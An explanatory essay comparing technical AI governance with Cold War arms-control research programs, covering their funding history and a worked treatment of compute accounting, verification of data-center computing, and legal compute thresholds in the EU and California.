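# Technical AI governance compared with Cold War science-and-security programs

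## What technical AI governance is, and the claim that it succeeds Cold War arms control research

Technical AI governance is a young research field that supplies the measurements and tools that AI rules depend on. Its researchers measure computing power, check how companies use AI chips, and test what AI systems can do. Several writers have compared the experts AI policy now needs with the scientists who worked on nuclear arms control during the Cold War, and some want new institutions modeled on those of that period.

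A typical problem in the field is how an official can determine whether a company's new model falls under a law that requires companies to report any training run above a certain amount of computing. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set such a threshold at 10^26 operations. A model is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from a huge set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. In training, the developer sets the weights by running large quantities of data through the program and adjusting them a little at a time until the output improves. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Both training and inference run on AI chips, processors that do simple arithmetic many times in parallel, which companies house by the thousand in data centers. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations,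 or FLOP, used to train a model, where each operation is roughly one addition or multiplication.

Suppose the company reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP for its main run and another 2 × 10^25 for having an older model write practice material for the new one. If the second figure counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies; otherwise the company is 10% under the limit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists how to treat computing used for auxiliary processes as an unsettled question. Engineers cannot settle it alone. In the talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall described a back-and-forth in which technical experts propose what to count, officials see how many models each version would cover and say they wanted only a handful, and the experts revise the proposal.

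### The definition and the grid

Reuel and Bucknall define technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI" in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2025. They use "technical" to cover the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "governance" to cover the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI.

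Technical work can help AI governance in three ways. It can identify where governance is needed. For example, someone who tracks progress in AI video generation can warn of convincing fakes before they spread. It can also inform the choice between policies, since whether a registration rule works better than a disclosure rule may depend on technical details. Finally, it can improve the policies themselves by building ways to enforce or comply with them. Bucknall uses watermarking as an example of what goes wrong without this work. Watermarking embeds a hidden signal in AI output so that software can recognize it later. Policymakers enthusiastically took up the idea while it was still uncertain whether any watermark could survive a determined attempt to remove it. In text, simple rewording may be enough to remove one.

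To map the field, Reuel and colleagues cross six capacities, things a governing body might want to be able to do, with four targets, the parts of AI development to which it might do them. Two of the capacities run across all the targets. Operationalization is the translation of goals into workable requirements, as in the FLOP example, and ecosystem monitoring is the study of how AI development as a whole is changing. The other four make a grid of sixteen cells, most of which hold several problems. One from each, in plain words:

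| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find problematic training data | Classify computing jobs | Make tests of models reliable | Measure effects on society |
| Access | Open datasets to outsiders without breaching privacy | Provide computing to researchers | Open models to outside testers | Share records of use |
| Verification | Confirm which data a developer used | Confirm where a chip is | Confirm a model's claimed properties | Confirm that the audited model is the one in service |
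| Security | Prevent extraction of training data | Make hardware tamper-resistant | Prevent theft of weights | Detect attacks on a model |

One problem in technical AI governance is classifying computing jobs. Cloud companies already collect coarse data on what each customer runs on rented chips. Patterns in processor use might show whether a job is training, inference or something unrelated to AI, such as a climate simulation, without anyone reading the customer's code. But a customer could disguise a training run by splitting it across several accounts or adding noise, so the method has to work even when customers try to defeat it.

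It is hard to confirm which data a developer used, because a company can show an auditor a clean dataset and then train on a different one. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a procedure for developers to show that a particular set of weights came from a particular dataset. Reuel and colleagues report that the procedure can miss small additions of harmful data and that it requires the developer to hand over data, weights and code, which few companies would do willingly.

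The location of chips matters because the United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones, and smugglers evade the restrictions. Under one proposal, a trusted server would send a signal to a chip and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server.

### Where the field stops

Alignment research changes how models behave, with the goal of making them pursue the aims people intend. Technical AI governance gives people ways to learn about a model or control its use, mostly without changing the model itself. For example, training a model to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon is alignment work, while a method for regulators to confirm that the version on sale is the one that refuses is governance work. Reuel and colleagues exclude work that directly improves a model's safety or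 performance, though they concede that security is a borderline case.

Other AI governance questions can be answered by policy analysis without engineering. One is how to give countries that AI affects a say in international decisions. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) proposes a research institute to study others. He writes that it would need no access to models or training data because it would study actors, incentives and institutions.

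Some work fits the definition only partly. Staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), for example, have collected the Chinese military's purchase contracts and sorted them by what the buyer wants AI for. The purpose fits, since such a dataset can show officials where to intervene and ecosystem monitoring includes supply-chain mapping, but the method fits less well, because reading tenders in Chinese takes language skills and knowledge of the institutions rather than physics or computer science. The work becomes technical under the definition once someone calculates how large a model the buyer could train with the chips in those contracts.

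Designing a tamper-proof enclosure for an AI chip is clearly technical work, but whether it counts as technical AI governance depends on its purpose. A current runs through the enclosure's wrapping, and anyone who drills into it disturbs the current, causing the chip to erase its secrets or destroy itself. The enclosure is hard to engineer because advanced chips need heavy cooling and fast connections to neighboring chips, and both must pass through the wall. A manufacturer might want the enclosure only to stop rivals from copying its chip design, which has nothing to do with governance. The work belongs to the field if, for example, an inspector relies on the enclosure to trust the chip's own record of what it computed. Two people counting the field's researchers could therefore reasonably reach quite different totals.

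### The argument for succession

Arms control is diplomacy that restricts the development, testing, production, deployment or use of particular weapons in order to reduce the risk of war. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) explain that non-proliferation treaties are meant to keep states from obtaining the underlying technology, while the bans on land mines and cluster munitions forbid the weapon without restricting the technology. Treaties such as New START, the US-Russian agreement that expired in February 2026, allow a weapon but limit its numbers. Other rules govern how armies may use a weapon in war.

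Verification is how parties to an agreement check whether the others are complying. An agreement's political feasibility can depend on it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Verification systems differ in how much inspectors may see, whether the parties or a third party carry out inspections, and whether visits happen automatically or only on request (Uppsala University, 2026).

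Enforcing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required scientific work. The treaty banned the Soviet Union's SS-20 missile but not its SS-25, which looked identical from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), experts developed a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Diplomats could not have made that distinction from the treaty's text, just as the official with the FLOP limit cannot resolve her question from the statute alone.

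The claim that technical AI governance succeeds this older research has four steps:

1. Decisions about AI turn on technical facts that officials cannot establish alone.
2. The same held for nuclear weapons, and science-and-security programs supplied both the facts and the people.
3. Technical AI governance now supplies both for AI.
4. So technical AI governance is the successor of those programs, and its backers should build it alike.

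A science-and-security program was a university unit where natural scientists and political analysts worked together to study weapons and arms control and train successors. These programs typically had foundation money, and the Ford Foundation funded several with grants in 1973.

Different writers supply different steps. For the first, Bucknall points to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers score how much AI developers disclose. Developers averaged 89 percent for disclosure about their models' capabilities, but 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for measures against those risks and 15 percent for real-world effects. He acknowledges that the last figure may be low partly because the companies don't know the effects either. A related lesson from past treaties, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), is that the bodies that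 run an agreement need strong technical expertise of their own, because technology changes while the agreement is in force.

*Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) gives a general version of the second step. McNamara credits "epistemic communities", networks of experts with shared knowledge and aims, with shaping nuclear arms control, and thinks AI needs similar ones. In *How to Study Arms Control*, Spangenburg describes a fellowship at Stanford's arms control center that set out to "restock the talent pool" of scientists able to act as critics, and whose recruits included the physicist and astronaut Sally Ride. The MacArthur Foundation's *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons* makes the same case for Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, and adds that the world needs another generation of such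 researchers.

The closest support for the third step comes from Mauricio Baker, one of Reuel and Bucknall's co-authors. His *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) uses the history of nuclear inspection as a guide to AI treaties and concludes that researchers should prepare secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information. A later proposal in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, describes a joint technical secretariat that would compare records of chip use with inventories of chips, much as an inspectorate might compare declared warheads with what it finds. Both sources concern facts, and there is less evidence about people. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), who come from nuclear nonproliferation, describe the pool of qualified talent for security work at AI companies as shallow.

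Wallsten comes closest to the fourth. His model is the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose analysts and their associates developed ideas such as crisis stability and second-strike capability over roughly fifteen years. He wants about fourteen resident scholars, a budget of about $12 million a year, and an endowment that the donor cannot take back. But RAND was not a university program, and much of the work Wallsten proposes for his scholars falls outside technical AI governance. Slaughter and Chehade (2023) prefer the Pugwash movement as a model. It began in 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in a village in Nova Scotia to discuss nuclear dangers.

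The fourth step also combines a description, that one field succeeds another, with a recommendation to organize the new field like the old one. The recommendation depends on a further premise, usually unstated, that the old programs were useful because of how they were organized and that the same organization would be useful for AI.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology, and the National Institute for Public Policy considers it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. Both objections target the likeness between the technologies. Wallsten denies that likeness but still wants a RAND for AI, because both technologies raised strategic questions for which no one had the concepts. The objections apply more directly to the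 third step, because researchers can supply only facts they have ways to measure. Fujimoto and Benz, who favor the comparison, concede that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements any trained expert could check, and that no equivalent yet exists for detecting in advance that an AI system will do harm. They look to computing power as something inspectors could at least count.

### Three senses of "successor"

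Step 3 is the claim that technical AI governance is a functional successor to Cold War arms control research, meaning that it does the same job. Step 1 is the reason that job exists. The test is whether officials can use the field's measurements to answer questions they face, and whether the answers are good enough to act on.

An institutional successor shares the earlier programs' features, such as being based at a university and combining scientists with political analysts. This sense of "successor" matters for the claim in step 2 that a particular kind of institution deserves the credit, and for the advice in step 4 to build another.

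A genealogical successor inherits people and money from the earlier field, so the move from step 2 to step 3 is at issue here. Career histories and grant records could show whether scientists from the old programs, or their students, moved into AI, and whether the same foundations funded the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* lists a small group that includes people who develop monitoring technology for future arms control agreements at the US nuclear weapons agency. However, they joined to study how AI affects nuclear policy, which is a narrower subject than AI governance.

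A project can inherit the people and traditions of Cold War arms control research without doing the same technical work, or do the work without that inheritance. In April 2026 a nonproliferation center in California gathered more than 100 experts at Asilomar to discuss AI and weapons of mass destruction. The organizers, including Shaw and colleagues, came from arms control and took Pugwash as their inspiration, but the conference produced seven principles and no method of measurement. Engineers at a cloud company who wrote a reliable classifier for training runs would be doing part of the earlier researchers' work, even if they had no ties to arms control.

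## How Cold War science-and-security programs were built

By the early 1970s, the American scientists who had built the first nuclear weapons and then advised presidents on how to limit them were growing old. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, worried about who would replace them. He had attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957 and joined an advisory committee on disarmament at President Eisenhower's invitation in 1960. According to *Our History*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, which grew out of his work, Doty noticed that universities offered no courses on arms control or international security, so nobody was preparing new experts. McGeorge Bundy shared the worry and, as head of the Ford Foundation since 1966, had the means to act on it. He had previously been dean of Harvard's faculty and then President Kennedy's national security adviser.

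According to Harvard lore, the two men sketched the idea of university arms control centers on a napkin, over a pitcher of martinis, at a summer meeting in Aspen, Colorado. The Harvard center's own chronicler says only that the story might be true. The idea had some precedent, since Ford had paid for an arms control study group of Harvard and MIT professors in the early 1960s. But much of the earlier money for university research on security had come from the government, some of it secretly.

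In March 1973, Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Harvard received $3 million and Cornell $400,000 over five years, and MIT, Stanford and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva also received grants. Bundy skipped the foundation's usual procedures, and Ford chose the universities on its own initiative. Because Ford picked places whose scientists had already advised presidents and met Soviet colleagues, some of what the programs later achieved may be due more to those scientists than to how the programs were organized.

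### Harvard and Cornell

Harvard spent its money mainly on people early in their careers. Its Program for Science and International Affairs supported 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in 1973–74. A year later it had 21 research fellows and a directing staff of four, led by Doty. Over the next quarter century it hosted more than 400 fellows, or about 16 a year. The Belfer Center counted over 1,400 alumni by 2023, but that figure also includes faculty, students and staff. The program also published the quarterly journal *International Security*, with Doty as editor-in-chief.

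Cornell's Peace Studies Program started earlier and with fewer resources. Franklin Long, a chemist, founded it in 1970, three years before the Ford grant. Long had served on Eisenhower's science advisory committee and as assistant director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In the late 1960s, he was in line to direct the National Science Foundation, but President Nixon rejected him after learning that he opposed missile defenses.

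For the program's first project, physicists and political scientists used public sources to study the American bombing of Indochina. They assessed the harm to civilians and, unusually for the time, the long-term environmental damage. They opposed the war, but instructors at US military academies later assigned their 1972 book.

The founders of Cornell's program chose to put "peace" in its name, although the other universities preferred "international security". Its faculty spent less time in Washington than Harvard's did, perhaps partly because Ithaca is hard to get to. Ashton Carter of Harvard and William Perry of Stanford became secretaries of defense, while Cornell was better known for critics of the arms race such as the astronomer Carl Sagan. The same foundation had, in the same year, funded one program whose members often went into government and another whose members mostly criticized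 it from outside.

### The endowments

A five-year grant can pay for fellows, but it gives a university little reason to build anything permanent. In 1977 Ford gave Harvard $4 million to turn Doty's program into the Center for Science and International Affairs, the first research center at the Kennedy School of Government. The Harvard Crimson quoted Ira Jackson, an associate dean, calling it one of the largest gifts in Harvard's history. Some of the money paid for expansion, and the rest went into an endowment, a fund whose investment income supports an activity indefinitely.

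Jackson told Kendall, in *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, that the center would no longer have to do "job shop" studies under government contract or rely on "soft" annual grants. A contractor has to study the questions the government chooses, and a researcher on annual grants may have to leave before a treaty negotiation ends. In 1997 the Belfer family endowed the center again, and it took their name.

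Ford's 1978 arrangement with Cornell was smaller and more elaborate. Ford gave $500,000 on condition that the university add $250,000. The resulting $750,000 fund would support the program for ten years and then become a permanent endowment. Cornell also promised to pay the program $30,000 a year on top of the fund's income, and to raise that sum as the university's budget grew. Adjusted only for inflation, $30,000 would have been nearly $150,000 by 2025.

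Cornell never paid the money. It provided some office space and administrative help, but less over time. Its president had also promised Ford to look for additional endowment, but a Cornell vice president acknowledged in a 1983 memorandum that the university had not done so. Members of the program were still pressing the claim in 2016. Most of this history comes from program members, but the memorandum came from the administration.

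### The money after the Cold War

The MacArthur Foundation and, on a smaller scale, the Carnegie Corporation of New York joined Ford in the 1980s. Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser on MacArthur's board, led the creation of its peace and security program in 1984. The program began with a $25 million plan, according to The Harvard Crimson's *International Studies Gets Funding Lift*. Its first director, Ruth Adams, had attended the 1957 Pugwash meeting and edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In seven years she gave $133 million to 655 recipients, from universities to individual writers and activists.

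Wiesner wanted to fund graduate students and postdoctoral researchers because he expected them to ask "rude questions" of established scholars, as Benedict, Platz and Schlater recount in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*. Kennette Benedict, who later directed the program, recalls that the Vietnam War had turned many young people away from the field. Bundy had helped expand that war and later did much to recruit the next generation.

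When the Cold War ended, the Ford Foundation moved most of its attention to social justice and education in the United States. Two smaller funders, the W. Alton Jones and Merck foundations, stopped funding international security work in the autumn of 2001. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also made grants, lost millions because all its income came from stock in AOL Time Warner.

The universities had not made up the difference. In Physics Today's *MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions* (2003), the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel said he knew of no new faculty appointment in the field since the end of the Cold War. Judith Reppy, of Cornell's program, said the program had no PhD students working on nuclear weapons.

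The MacArthur Foundation started its Science, Technology and Security Initiative in 2002. Jonathan Fanton, the foundation's president, explained that the scientists whom the Manhattan Project and the Cold War had drawn into public policy were leaving, along with their students. "We need a successor generation," he said. Doty and Bundy had said much the same thirty years earlier. Harvard had trained hundreds of fellows in the meantime, but scientists who wanted to stay at a university had few positions to apply for.

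The new scheme therefore paid for posts. In *MacArthur Launches $50 Million Science, Technology and Security Initiative* (2003), the foundation promised ten tenured positions for scientists and engineers at American universities and 100 temporary ones for postdoctoral and mid-career researchers. Physics Today had reported only five tenured posts a few months earlier. The universities agreed to keep the posts after MacArthur's money ran out.

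Many grantees used the money for existing positions. Cornell created a new one, shared by its Peace Studies Program and its department of science and technology studies. It went to Kathleen Vogel, a specialist in biological weapons, according to *Grant for Peace Studies Renewed* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2006). Princeton used its grant to recruit Christopher Chyba, who became co-director of its program in 2005, according to The Daily Princetonian (2006). A second round of nearly $8 million included money for two tenured posts at the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to the MacArthur Foundation's announcement, *Four Research Universities Receive $8 Million in MacArthur Support*. By then much of the research concerned terrorism, disease and attacks on computer networks rather than Soviet missiles.

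The MacArthur Foundation later changed its approach again, spending about $100 million from 2015 to 2020 on what it called a "Big Bet", a program with a fixed end date and specific goals. It wanted the treaties and institutions that restrain nuclear weapons to be more stable by 2025, and countries to negotiate an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. It hired an outside firm, ORS Impact, to evaluate the program.

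The evaluation, which MacArthur published in 2021, covered 228 grants and found no clear path to either goal. The number of nuclear weapons had barely changed, and the treaties and institutions were considerably weaker than in 2015, partly because American leadership had declined. ORS Impact still credited the grantees with producing credible policy proposals and keeping talks between rival countries going. MacArthur warned readers not to treat the findings as a judgment on the wider field.

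That warning is fair, because the evaluators asked whether a large set of grants could bring about a diplomatic result on schedule, not whether a university program trains useful experts. Their findings still mattered to those programs, because MacArthur ended its nuclear grants in 2023 after spending another $30 million on final grants. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that the field would be short about $5 million a year even with help from new funders.

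### Seven features

Seven features stand out from this history. They describe a type of institution, and few programs had all of them.

1. Long-term money tied to a university. Harvard's endowment is the clearest case. An MIT program on technology and international security had to manage with much less certainty. It received four grants from MacArthur between 1988 and 1994, worth $580,000 in all, mostly for particular studies, as the foundation's page on *Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Program in Science and Technology for International Security* shows. An endowment protects a program when its funder loses interest, but Cornell's experience suggests that it offers less protection against the university itself.

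2. Permanent posts for scientists. Doty and Long could work on arms control because they were already established chemists. Younger scientists had a harder time. Von Hippel said that physics departments did not regard the analysis of nuclear weapons policy as physics, and that biologists who worked on biological weapons policy had the same problem. A scientist who took up such work therefore risked not getting tenure. Some universities got around this by putting the new posts in schools of public policy or international affairs.

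3. Fellowships that train successors. Harvard's 400 fellows are the main evidence, and MacArthur's 100 temporary positions served the same purpose. Cornell worked on a smaller scale, with one new postdoctoral researcher a year under its 2006 grant. Some fellows later held the government jobs that needed their training. Bonnie Jenkins, for example, did research at Harvard with MacArthur's support and became the State Department's under secretary for arms control, as the foundation recalls in *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*.

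4. Scientists and political analysts in one unit. Cornell's study of the bombing in Indochina brought physicists and political scientists together on one book. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which dates from 1974, combines technical research with policy analysis, according to MacArthur's page on *Princeton University, School of Public and International Affairs*. Arms control needs both kinds of knowledge. A physicist can work out what a detector would reveal about a warhead, but someone also has to ask whether the other country would ever let the detector in.

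5. Access to secret information combined with freedom to criticize. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist, advised the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos while arguing publicly for arms control. Few scientists managed both. Von Hippel observed that many physicists consulted for the government on weapons but that few taught the subject or did unclassified research on it at their universities.

6. Working contact with the rival state's scientists. Doty worked with Soviet colleagues, and Ford paid for a series of meetings between American and Soviet scientists. MacArthur later funded a trip on which Western scientists boarded a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles to take joint measurements.

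7. A government body that needs the results. Long had worked at the US arms control agency before he founded Cornell's program, so he knew from experience which questions officials had to answer. A program without such a body to advise can still publish, but it has to find its own way to the people who negotiate.

Harvard came closest to the full list. Cornell had the mix of disciplines and a founder, Long, who knew the government well, but it had little money and got its new post for a scientist only with the MacArthur grant. The features also come from different periods. Ford created the endowments in the 1970s, while MacArthur's permanent posts date from after the Cold War. Copying "the Cold War model" would therefore mean combining features that rarely existed together.

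### Did the programs matter?

The best-known argument that arms control experts influenced policy is Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). Adler, a political scientist, points out that no leader had experienced a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on theories and models to judge how one might start. A network of American experts supplied these. The US government based its negotiations on the experts' ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union, and the two countries built them into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

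The central idea was that both countries are safer when neither can gain by striking first. By this reasoning, missile defenses were more dangerous than they looked. A country that expected to shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation might be tempted to attack, and its rival, fearing this, might attack first. The treaty therefore restricted these defenses. Without this theory, it would be hard to explain why two enemies agreed to leave themselves open to attack.

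But the treaty came a year before Ford's grants. The experts in Adler's history had learned their trade in wartime laboratories, at RAND, in summer studies for the military and on government committees. Wiesner, for instance, was staff director of a government study of whether the United States could protect its people in a nuclear war, and during that work he became convinced that it could not. Adler's history is good evidence that experts with this background could change policy, but much weaker evidence for the university programs, which Ford created to replace those experts once they retired. Adler was also close to his subject, since the Harvard center that Doty founded helped pay for his research.

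Other writers accept that the experts had influence but doubt that it did much good. During the negotiations of the 1970s, the two superpowers kept adding weapons until each had tens of thousands. Critics such as the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal concluded that the agreements had codified the arms race instead of ending it.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg came close to agreeing in his introduction to Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation*, which covers the year to February 1977 of a program that Ford funded. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the superpowers had agreed to limit the number of their missiles. Lederberg wrote that at best the limits had sped up improvements in the quality of weapons, and at worst they had set a floor as well as a ceiling. A military that may not build more missiles can still make each one more accurate, and it may treat the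 permitted maximum as a target. Lederberg did see some value in the talks themselves, because each side learned what the other feared. Grantees usually have good reason to tell a funder that their field is succeeding, so his doubts deserve some weight.

Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, makes a broader accusation in his book *Strange Stability*, which he summarized in Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). He found that strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before anyone had a theory of stability, and that they often used the theory to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. His account differs from the usual one, in which independent scientists worked out what would keep the peace and then restrained the military. Many of the scientists represented weapons contractors and other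 parts of the national security state, and they consistently recommended more weapons research and dismissed disarmament as impossible to verify. Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Stability* adds that the scientists who advised the government and warned the public were also developing the weapons.

Wilson and Adler agree that these experts mattered, and disagree mainly about why they held their beliefs. An adviser with an interest in the outcome can still be right. A submarine that the enemy cannot find reduces the benefit of attacking first, even if its manufacturer profits. The argument about verification is more worrying, because whether inspectors could confirm that a country had disarmed is partly a technical question, and outsiders had to take the scientists' word for the answer. If the scientists' employers would have lost business under disarmament, officials had reason to want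 a second opinion from someone with no such employer.

Harvard's endowment was meant to provide that kind of independence, at least from government contracts. But foundations have their own preferences. In 2015, Reppy and a colleague asked MacArthur to continue a project on nuclear disarmament, and the staff told them to change the subject to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers".

Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst who defends the foundations' record, argues in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that people overlook success in this field because much of it consists of events that did not happen, such as nuclear explosions and weapons thefts. This is plausible, but it does not show which programs made a difference, since they can all claim to have prevented the same events.

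The Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991 is a better test because it came after the programs. Under the act, named for Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the United States paid to dismantle and secure weapons in the former Soviet Union. The Belfer Center calls the law a direct result of its work. Benedict gives some of the credit to MacArthur, which had funded research by Carter, Perry and others on how rival countries could cooperate to reduce threats. She remembers MacArthur-funded experts discussing the idea with Nunn and Lugar at a gathering for members of Congress. But she dates that meeting to about 1992, after the law had passed, so either her date is slightly off or the conversation influenced how the program developed rather than the law itself. Both accounts also come from organizations praising their own work. Still, they connect particular researchers from the university programs to the senators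 behind the law, which Adler's history of the ABM Treaty cannot do.

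## Compute accounting

Compute accounting means estimating how much computing an AI developer did and for what, and checking that the declared uses add up to the total available. It resembles the bookkeeping of nuclear inspectors more than any other work in technical AI governance does. Laws in the European Union and California already depend on part of it, because they attach duties to the amount of computing used in training.

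Compute accounting covers two tasks. The first is to estimate the training compute of a single model, which is all that a law with a compute threshold requires. The second is to check whether the jobs that a data center's operator declared account for everything its chips did. Earlier writers mostly used the term for estimates alone, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) widened it to include the second task. An estimate is enough for a regulator who trusts the company, but a rival state also needs the data center check, because an accurate figure for one model does not rule out a second model that nobody declared.

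### Estimating one training run

One formula starts from the design of the model:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are essentially its weights, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those are counted.

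The formula ignores some of the extra computation that long texts require, but the error is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), applied the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed calculation.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

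training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the maximum speed listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60%, while *Estimation*, the guide to the research organization Epoch AI's database of models, gives 30% to 50% for large runs.

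A hypothetical developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer's 16,000 chips each have a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and reach 40% utilization. Together they do 6.4 × 10^18 useful operations per second, so the run takes about 65 days.

Erben and colleagues report that the two formulas give results that differ by a factor of 1.4 on average when a developer discloses enough to use both. They prefer the hardware method for regulation because it captures the computing regardless of training technique, and because companies guard their chip logs less closely than their model designs and datasets. Epoch AI prefers to count operations because it usually has to guess the utilization when it uses the hardware method. They disagree mostly because a regulator can demand the logs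 and Epoch AI cannot.

Outside estimates of a model's compute can be very rough. Epoch AI's best confidence category allows for an error of a factor of three either way, and its worst, which includes GPT-4, allows for a factor of 31. Even in the best category, an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP means the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 6 × 10^25, so an official could not use it to determine whether the model exceeds 10^25.

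### Checking a whole data center

Suppose inspectors learn that the hypothetical developer's cluster ran for 90 days rather than 65. At 40% utilization, it would have performed about 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, of which the declared model accounts for 3.6 × 10^25. The remaining 1.4 × 10^25 exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the developer could have used it to train an undeclared model that the law covers. The developer could also have used it for failed experiments or for serving customers.

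The gap may not even exist, because it depends heavily on the utilization figure:

| Utilization | Computing done in 90 days (FLOP) | Not explained by the declared model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7 × 10^25 | 0.1 × 10^25 |
| 36% | 4.5 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 44% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

An error of four percentage points in utilization shifts the total by about 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to move the unexplained compute across the EU's threshold. Across Epoch AI's ordinary range of utilization, the unexplained compute varies from almost nothing to more than two and a half times the threshold. A dishonest operator can exploit this by underreporting utilization. If its chips reach 50% and it reports 30%, it can finish the declared model in 52 days and use the other 38 for something else, and the declared model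 will still account for nearly all the compute implied by its report.

No simple measurement gives a chip's rate of computation. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. They describe three ways to account for the computation using sensors outside the chips, such as electricity meters.

The simplest approach is to assume that the operator is efficient. Inspectors count the hours the chips were active and attribute to the declared model only the hours it would have needed at a high utilization. The operator then gains nothing by claiming to be inefficient, but honest operators can be wrongly suspected. If the inspectors assume 50% utilization and the operator achieved 40%, they will attribute only 52 days of its 65-day run to the declared model, and the other 13 will look like 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP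 of secret work. Inspectors could offer technical help so that the operator reaches the assumed level, but between rival states that would be a transfer of technology.

Inspectors can also estimate computation from electricity use, by multiplying the energy the chips consume by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy. That ratio changes with the type of arithmetic, memory traffic, and temperature. During training, chips also often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result, so they perform more operations than the model needs. Inspectors would have to limit how much repeated calculation they accept as an explanation for extra operations.

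The same power reading may also fit several jobs. Suppose one server could have done either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server either 200 of A or 100 of B. If the operator runs B on the first and A on the second but claims the reverse, it hides half of its work. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors reject combinations of claims that would waste this much capacity.

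Inspectors could also check whether a computing job's power use and data movement over time match the pattern they expect from the declared job. This works well alongside the efficiency assumption, since a trick that raises utilization might also change the pattern. But an operator might be able to finish a job in fewer hours while keeping its pattern, and the researchers leave open how feasible that is.

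Network taps and security features inside the chips could eventually measure compute use more directly. Either way, the method can only account for compute in data centers that inspectors know about.

### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer may argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing it.

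The US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 had set a threshold ten times higher. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey published in September, lists no federal successor.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, questioning whether the state should regulate by cost and number of computations rather than by actual risk. A narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It also sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialized dataset. The hypothetical model, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would fall under the EU's threshold rule but not California's.

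A lower compute threshold gives officials more models to examine. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found about 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10^26. Erben and colleagues' projections for several dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25. They recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but the EU has kept it at 10^25.

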